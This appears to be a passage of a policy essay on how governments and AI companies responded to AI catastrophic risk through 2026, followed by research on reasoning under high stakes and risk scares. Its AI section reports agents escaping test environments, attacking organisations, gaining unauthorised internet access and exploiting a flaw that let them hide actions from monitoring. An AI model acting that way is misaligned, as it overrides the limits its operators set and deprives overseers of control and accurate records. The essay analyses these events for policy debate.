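By December 2026, OpenAI had twice paused the training of its most advanced systems, President Trump had signed a safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies, and Britain's prime minister was seeking an international agreement. But neither the United States nor Britain had passed a national law to prevent an AI catastrophe. The first premise of the hopeful argument has held up best, because elites have seen signs of danger. They have begun to act, but mostly through voluntary measures that companies can abandon, and nobody has shown that these are enough.

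### Before the summer of 2026

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control, but few politicians paid attention to the idea until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that the most capable AI systems could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration put no limits on anyone, but Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such systems.

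Support weakened when action would have placed burdens on AI developers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI opposed it, fifteen months after its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

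In 2025 the US federal government gave AI risk even less attention. Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers to share safety test results, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But in California, Newsom signed a narrower law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York adopted a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

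The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking rules that include requirements to assess and reduce the most serious risks.

### Did elites see the signs?

The incidents of summer 2026 are the nearest thing so far to a warning shot. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had reported an incident of its own. In these cases, he said, operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it alone for hours or days,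 and the agent chose its own method and did things they had not intended.

These incidents show developers losing control of a system, not just building a more capable one. That makes them better evidence of danger than the rising test scores that the hopeful argument mostly relied on in 2013. They also fit Rohin Shah's expectation that AI would fail in small ways before it could fail catastrophically. The harm was limited, and companies had time to look for the fault.

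Elites outside the technology industry noticed the risks too. In November the Bank of England warned about the most advanced models, and its governor called for more international cooperation in testing them. The National Cyber Security Centre said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Both warnings were about attacks by people using AI, so they are weaker evidence that officials fear AI escaping human control.

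The US Congress showed the most alarm after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By then, the July attack had been public for nearly eight weeks. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action.

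Congress was in recess for much of that time, but members were also in recess when they responded to Coxon, so the recess doesn't fully explain the delay. Coxon's warning added little evidence about what AI could do, and it may have mattered mainly because it made members less afraid of looking foolish.

The signs did not persuade one senior Democrat, who thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

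### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed down at some disadvantage to itself. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

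The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during its second training pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It resumed training on 1 October. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

By stopping, OpenAI risked letting a competitor release a better product first, which suggests real concern. But the second pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to start again. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected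 its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the fixes.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in a published essay to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to do the same.

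Their agreement could be sincere and still change little, because a company that slows down alone does badly, as in the race James Miller described. A company can invite evaluators in without falling behind, which may be why companies promised that first.

Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to playing Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of dying. That is lower than Amodei's figure, but a future that goes very badly need not mean that everyone dies. Someone who believes such odds and keeps building may fear that a less careful rival would get there first, or may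 want the profit. We can't tell which from Amodei's statements, but we could learn more from how he responds to a binding rule that would make his company lose its lead.

### What Washington did

In early August the American government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) notes that the review's terms were unclear and that industry observers doubted it would have much force.

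Congress came back in mid-September to calls for action from both parties, but the House had only four working days left before the election campaign. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed emergency action. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

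Some senators sought narrower bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

The White House got company leaders to make promises instead. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Days later, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry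 (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, an incident described in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and began planning a system for companies to report breaches. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

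CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January. Each company also "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

The accord may be more enforceable than it looks. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that announced an audit and never carried it out might be in legal trouble. But a company could keep its promises under the accord and still build a dangerous system.

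### Britain and China

The British government has spoken about losing control of AI more plainly than the White House has. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety. He wants other countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI must be kept from people who would misuse it.

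Britain has also put money towards biosecurity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for an initiative to guard against biological threats, alongside measures to help British AI firms grow.

Britain still has no law on advanced AI. In October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A House of Commons committee has since asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The committee found ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Officials have no legal right to examine a model, so the AI Security Institute can test one only if its developer cooperates. Developers don't have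 to report accidents or near misses, and nobody has the power to stop unsafe development.

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September. Axios reported that the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on further talks. The agreement could matter a great deal, because fear of China is the usual American argument against slowing AI development. But the week of the summit, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to global control of AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

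### How far has each group got?

The five levels of seriousness, from lowest to highest, are having heard of a risk, believing in it, prioritizing it, spending on it and responding adequately. Surveys could show what politicians believe, but there seems to be no large survey of national legislators on catastrophic AI risk. The survey of 129 American state legislators covered AI and party politics more broadly, and it is too small to infer much from about legislators elsewhere.

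Public statements are a poor measure of what a whole group thinks. If 50 of the 535 members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's warning, the other 485 might be unconvinced, busy or waiting for their leaders. The table is therefore based on what each group has done, where possible.

| Group | Level reached | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of leading AI companies | Spending, for short periods | OpenAI's two pauses | Anyone outside who can make them stop |
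| White House | Spending officials' time | Accord and task force | Binding rules |
| Republican leaders in Congress | Having heard of the risk | Johnson's replies to the warnings | Belief that the danger is large |
| Democratic leaders in Congress | Belief, with a promise of priority | Statements and committee plans | A vote on a law |
| British government | Spending | Biosecurity money, cabinet committee | A law |
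| California and New York | Spending political capital | Laws kept despite federal threats | Power to halt a dangerous system |
| European Union | Spending political capital | Binding rules with large fines | Much reach over systems that companies never sell |
| China's government | Belief, at least in public | Bletchley declaration, talks with America | Evidence of what it would give up |

The White House doesn't fit the levels well. Trump has called the alarm a hoax, yet his officials hold meetings, set deadlines and demand reports. They may take the risk more seriously than he does, or he may want credit for acting if something goes wrong. Either way, a government can do useful work on a danger its leader says he doesn't believe in, though the work may stop as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

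### Is the action enough?

Experts disagree about how large the danger is, so a modest test is whether anyone other than the developer can find out that a system is dangerous and stop it in time. Britain fails this test, according to its own committee. The American accord relies on auditors the companies hire, and those auditors have no power under it to stop a system.

Three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the administration's current practice official,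 which suggests that its "voluntary" review already has some force.

SAFE, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable, or require that people keep overseeing the development of new ones.

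Timing is its main weakness. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a system almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, then over 18 months the length would grow by a factor of

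2^(18/5) ≈ 12.

A model that can now complete a one-day task would be able to complete a twelve-day task by the time inspectors arrived. The trend may slow, and it covers only one kind of skill, but regulators who designed their tests around today's systems would probably have to redesign them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that violated the law could be broken up, and their executives could spend decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress meets.

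Such a ban needs a definition that a court could apply. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to resist being shut down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had arguably met the second criterion already. The ban might cover systems that companies sell today if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, developers could argue for years about whether theirs did.

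### Late but in earnest, or blocked?

On the more hopeful reading, elites were slow to start but now take AI risk seriously. Hashim and colleagues point out that politicians went from saying they should do something about AI to writing detailed bills in a few months. An earlier version of FRONTIER would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

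The less hopeful reading is that competition and divided government will stop most of these bills. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and up to 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives.

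Democrats also disagree about whether to ban superintelligence or just set reporting rules. Several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Lawmakers had still not decided by December whether federal rules should replace state ones. The White House's March proposals to Congress cover children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, so a compromise built on them could leave out catastrophic risk.

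Competition with China is a real obstacle to AI safety laws, but politicians don't treat it consistently. In December 2025 Trump's administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If the administration thought the race was too close for a safety law, it had good reason not to approve those sales. Leaders of both parties in the House now support chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, so Congress can agree on AI when the proposal hurts a rival more than American developers.

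Elites have responded quickly to AI risk when they could act alone, by pausing a training run, setting up a task force or funding a laboratory, but slowly when they needed the consent of a rival party, company or country. The same thing happened with ozone and climate change, which suggests that more alarm will not be enough by itself. Safety laws also need terms that let each side accept limits without falling behind.

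### The case for restraint

Johnson would say that governments have been right to hold back. He thinks technology leaders have overstated the danger of AI wiping out humanity, and that companies can slow down by themselves if they want to. He fears that a rushed law would give China the lead, which he calls a threat to every American. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejects Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but he would let the industry write its own rules first and then have Congress turn some of them into law.

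This has some merit, because experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, the incidents so far have done limited damage, and governments that act in a hurry often have to redo their work. Even some people who worry about superintelligence think Sanders goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach.

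These objections are strongest against a long pause or a permanent ban, which could delay medical advances and would be hard to enforce abroad. They are much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, because a report takes a developer little time to write and China learns nothing from it if the government keeps it secret. In reply to Johnson's faith in companies, Casar fairly argues that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

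Sanders admits that the experts' fears may turn out to be "misplaced", but he would act now because the possible loss is so great. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can reject that reasoning and still find compulsory reports useful. If companies are fixing their systems as well as Johnson expects, serious incidents should become rarer as the systems become more capable, and sceptics could then cite the reports as evidence instead of asking the public to trust the companies.

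## Do people reason better when the stakes are higher?

People try harder when more depends on their answer, but their answers often get no better. Most people also have little extra reason to think carefully about a danger as it grows, because their beliefs hardly affect what happens. The hopeful argument depends on whether elites are any different.

### Paying people to be right

Economists have often suspected that people would avoid the mistakes they make in psychology experiments if serious money were involved. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. In the main comparison, some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than their median monthly income.

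One problem was about breast cancer screening. Of every 1,000 women aged 40, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 95 of the 990 women who don't have cancer. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is therefore

8 / (8 + 95) = 0.078, or about 8%.

Most people guess far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Other problems tested whether an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates, whether they could identify which facts would disprove a rule, and whether they trusted a wrong first impression. In one problem of this last kind, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 shillings but actually costs 5.

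Students who could win the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on each question. On problems like the bat and ball, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Enke and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement on the other tasks. They had asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results, and the average prediction was an improvement of about a quarter.

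Extra effort can help people notice that their first answer is wrong, but it doesn't teach them a method they have never learned. Presenting a problem in a familiar way helped much more than money did. Students got 14% of answers right when they had to test a rule about coloured, numbered cards, but 57% when the same puzzle was about catching underage drinkers in a bar.

The students worked alone for a few minutes, whereas a government can hire a statistician. But advisers can help only if they know how to solve the problem, and there is no agreed method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

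### What does a wrong belief cost a voter?

The students at least had a personal reason to be right, which voters often lack. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Bryan Caplan imagines someone who could spend an hour studying politicians' records and would then vote for a candidate whose policies were worth $100 more to her. The hour is worth only $100 multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election, which is almost nothing.

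This explains why voters know little, but not why they are so often biased and sure of themselves. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, attributes this to "rational irrationality". People enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they indulge in the enjoyable ones when being wrong does them no harm. Someone can believe that her party understands the economy without suffering if she is wrong, but she would soon notice the consequences if she were as careless about her own rent.

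Let *L* be the harm a person would suffer from a bad policy, in money, and *p* the chance that her own choice decides whether the government adopts it. Then

expected cost of a wrong belief = *p* × *L*.

A larger danger gives a minister a much stronger reason to get AI policy right but leaves a voter almost as free to believe what she likes. Suppose a bad policy would do each of them $100,000 worth of harm. If the voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the policy, the expected cost of her wrong belief is one cent, rising to ten cents if the danger becomes ten times greater. If the minister has a 1 in 10 chance, the expected cost rises from $10,000 to $100,000.

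That calculation assumes she cares only about herself. If the policy would harm 330 million people equally and she cared about each of them a thousandth as much as about herself, the expected cost would be about $3,300, enough to justify some reading. Tyler Cowen, another economist, objected that Caplan's theory predicts worse voters than we see. *Myth of the Rational Academic* quotes his observation that many people believe in astrology but few demand that their leaders use it.

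Individual mistakes also do more damage because members of the same party often make the same ones. If the mistakes were random, voters who overestimated a danger would cancel out voters who underestimated it.

### Do better reasoners disagree more?

Being wrong about climate change does an individual almost no harm, but he could lose friends if his belief is unpopular. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a worker at an Oklahoma City oil refinery whose colleagues might shun him if he seemed anxious about the climate. He may be better off agreeing with them, whatever the evidence shows.

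One study tested 1,540 Americans on basic science and mathematics and asked them to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. People who favoured hierarchy and free enterprise rated it 3.15 on average, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values rated it 7.4. The gap was largest among those who understood science and numbers best, and the same was true for nuclear power. If the gap came from misunderstanding the science, it should have been smallest among them.

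However, these relationships were weak. In the first group, the correlation between skill and concern was −0.12, so skill accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in concern. A survey also can't show that people used their skill to defend their side.

In Kahan's next study, an experiment called *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, participants had to interpret a table of results that was easy to misread. For example, a table might show that crime fell in 210 of 300 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns and in 80 of 100 cities that didn't. The ban can look effective because 210 is the larger number, but crime fell in 70% of the cities with a ban and 80% of those without one. People who were good with numbers did much better than others when the table was about a skin cream. When it was about gun control, the answers of people who were good with numbers divided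 along political lines more than other people's did.

Several later studies did not find that pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the sample was representative enough. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But people who were good with numbers did better whether or not the answer suited their politics, so numerical skill didn't make the bias worse.

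Extra thought seems to strengthen the influence of people's existing beliefs rather than their partisanship. In the experiments in *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023), some participants had to judge an argument within 28 seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, and others could take their time. Those with more time judged the arguments more in line with what they already believed about climate change. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, thinking longer didn't increase the influence of party.

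That can be reasonable, since someone with good evidence for a view should be suspicious of a surprising argument against it. It also means that thinking hard may not bring people who start from different beliefs closer to agreement. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that highly educated people were more accurate about both climate change and immigration, but more divided only over climate change.

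Overall, the evidence suggests that people favour their own side's conclusions, but not that cleverer people generally do so more. Presenting evidence more simply can reduce the bias. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave British participants a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. So a legislator might judge a test of an AI system more fairly if the evaluators worked out the failure rates for her.

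### Dread and small probabilities

High stakes can also distort people's judgement by frightening them. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, but the League members ranked them 22nd.

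Slovic found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of how people saw a hazard. People dread dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Hazards are most unfamiliar when they are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread correlated most closely with how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity affected how they interpreted accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, but a small accident with a new technology can seem like a sign of worse to come.

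An AI that escapes human control is dreadful and unfamiliar, so people may overestimate the danger. But the experts' rankings of risks closely followed estimates of yearly deaths, which are little help in judging a catastrophe that has never happened.

Strong emotion can also make people insensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock.

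| Outcome to avoid | Median price at a 1% chance | Median price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance is 99 times as high in the last column, but the price of avoiding the shock is only about 1.4 times as high. Sunstein calls this "probability neglect" and argues that when people vividly picture a terrible outcome, they respond to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. The students only imagined the shock, and real money might have made them more careful. If extinction affects people in the same way, estimates of 1% and 25% may frighten a minister almost equally, although they could justify very different policies. Voters might also barely notice if a government reduced the chance from 25% to 1%.

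### Does anxiety make people think?

George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen gave a more hopeful account of fear in *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000). They argued that people usually rely on political habits, such as voting for the same party, but look for information and think again when something new and threatening makes them anxious. In American election surveys, voters who felt anxious about their own party's candidate relied less on party and more on policy.

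Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz objected in 2008 that cause and effect might be reversed in these surveys, because people who already dislike a candidate may be more likely to say that he makes them anxious. Experiments avoid this problem by making some participants anxious and not others. Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian asked some people to write down what worried them about immigration and others to write down anything that came to mind about it. Participants then browsed a website that had both threatening and reassuring stories. Those who had written about their worries paid more attention to the threatening stories, remembered them better and agreed with them more.

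Anxiety can therefore make people seek information without making them balanced. Whether it improves their judgement depends largely on how serious they already think the danger is. Reading the most alarming reports may make someone who has wrongly ignored a danger more accurate, but it will probably make someone who already exaggerates it less accurate.

### Having to explain oneself

People may also take more care when they must justify their judgement to others. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that this helps only under certain conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how the decision was reached,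 and have a legitimate reason to ask.

An earlier experiment by Tetlock shows why the audience's views matter. He asked people about controversial subjects such as capital punishment. Those who expected to explain their opinions to a stranger whose views they didn't know considered more sides of the question. Those who knew the stranger was liberal or conservative tended to move their stated opinions towards the stranger's, which took less thought.

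The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Accountability, like a large bonus, does little for people who don't know how to solve the problem. It can even make their judgments worse by encouraging them to use all the information they have, including what is irrelevant.

### Are elites any better placed?

Ministers and company leaders have more reason than voters to be right about AI, because their decisions are more likely to change what happens, including to themselves. High stakes should help them most with questions that can be answered by a known method, such as whether a company's security would stop a particular kind of attack, and much less with estimating the probability of extinction.

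But elites also have incentives unrelated to accuracy. A politician usually knows what her voters and party want to hear, and people tend to conform when they are accountable to an audience whose views they know. In *The Logic of Collective Belief*, Caplan argues that elections also favour politicians who sincerely share voters' mistakes.

Experiments give little reason to think politicians are immune to ordinary biases. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret evidence and found that their existing attitudes biased their answers. Giving them more evidence increased the bias. In experiments by Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018), serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than ordinary citizens to stick with a failing course after spending money on it. Neither study put the politicians'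 own lives or careers at risk, so they might take more care over real decisions. But they also have more to defend in a real decision, as does the head of an AI company who has spent billions of dollars on a new model.

If Lerner and Tetlock are right, outside scrutiny should work best before leaders commit to a plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let in outside evaluators. These evaluators should improve the companies' judgement most if they can question a plan before training starts, and if the companies can't choose only people whose answers they already know. If evaluators arrive just before a release, the companies may mostly give them reasons for going ahead.

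## Do more serious risks get better public debates?

A public debate can go badly even when the participants reason fairly well, because people copy one another, companies pay for arguments, and political parties take sides. These problems could shrink or grow as a risk becomes more serious.

The hopeful view, which could be called the scrutiny argument, is that serious risks attract able people, research money and close attention, so somebody finds the errors. The conflict argument is that dealing with a serious risk usually means some people lose money, freedom or status. Those people lobby against action, others become frightened, and politicians fight over the issue.

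Outside scrutiny quickly exposed a flawed study during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published a study, supposedly of 96,000 patients, that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) suspended its trial of the drug. Within days, outsiders noticed that the study counted more deaths in Australia than the Australian authorities had recorded, and three of its four authors retracted it on 4 June.

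The same journal took twelve years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study of twelve children, which suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, wrote that British vaccination rates were only then recovering from the scare. Both studies got enormous attention, but attention corrects errors quickly only if people have something to check. Anyone could compare the other study with public figures, while Wakefield's depended on confidential medical records.

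### How alarm spreads

Attention can also grow without adding information. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind and the more plausible the danger seems, so people talk about it even more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

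Some people join a cascade because they assume that others know something. Suppose the residents of a town think at first that their water is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each gets one private clue, which is right 60% of the time, and they announce their views in turn. If the first two say "dangerous", a third resident whose own clue points to safety has two clues against one, so she should say "dangerous" too. So should everyone after her. If the water is in fact safe, the chance that the first two clues are both wrong is

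0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The town therefore has at least a 16% chance of agreeing on a mistake, and a thousand people who agree may have no more evidence than the first two. Other people join to protect their reputations. They may doubt the danger but keep quiet to avoid seeming callous.

The main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but said they were not threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door organising protests, told residents to report every symptom and took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. The governor, who faced a close election, agreed to move 239 families.

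In 1980 a study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA could have other scientists review it, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites. By 1994 it had spent or committed $13.6 billion for the cleanup.

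Scrutiny corrected the scientific debate but did little to improve the public one. Scientists later discredited the chromosome study, and in 1982 the EPA reported finding no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and elsewhere. But anyone who questioned the alarming studies at the time risked being accused of a cover-up, and in 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste as their country's worst environmental problem.

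Probability neglect can add to the alarm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found that after a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water, people would pay no more to remove a risk than to remove one a tenth as large.

Slovic, who studied how people perceive risk, has more sympathy for the public than Sunstein, who prefers experts who count lives and dollars, according to LitCharts' guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Residents of Love Canal could reasonably object that nobody had asked them before building a school on a chemical dump, even if the chemicals made few people ill. The medical facts are also less settled than they seemed in 1999. Researchers at New York's health department reported in 2011 that women who lived in the area had somewhat more premature babies than expected, although the numbers were small.

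Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases as examples of harmful scares, so we can't use them to estimate how often cascades mislead people. They accept that campaigns that start cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they count the American civil rights movement as a cascade. An observer therefore has to know how large a danger is before calling the alarm excessive. Cascades can also spread calm, as in the smoke-filled room, where each student could take the others' stillness as a sign that nothing was wrong.

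### Organised doubt

Companies can pay people to play down a danger. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace one method to December 1953, when the heads of America's tobacco companies met in New York after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. They hired a public relations firm and only needed to keep the public unsure whether cigarettes were safe. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". To create that doubt, the companies funded research into other causes of cancer, called for more evidence and pressed journalists to report both sides.

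Some of the same people later disputed climate science. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds give out $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that defended President Reagan's missile defence plans and later cast doubt on global warming. Oreskes and Conway think he and his allies were motivated less by money than by a belief, formed during the Cold War, that regulation leads towards socialism.

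The method is hard to spot because a request for more evidence is often reasonable, whoever has paid for it.

The companies' internal documents, many of which came out through lawsuits, are strong evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of how much difference their campaigns made. Smokers had other reasons to ignore the warnings, including addiction. Merkley and Stecula's work on party cues suggests that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, which could have happened without any campaign.

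The makers of CFCs also disputed the science at first. DuPont, the largest, endorsed international limits in 1986, as it began to expect a market for substitutes. But scientists had reported the ozone hole the year before, so stronger evidence may have changed the company's position as much as the prospect of new sales.

### Two similar vaccines

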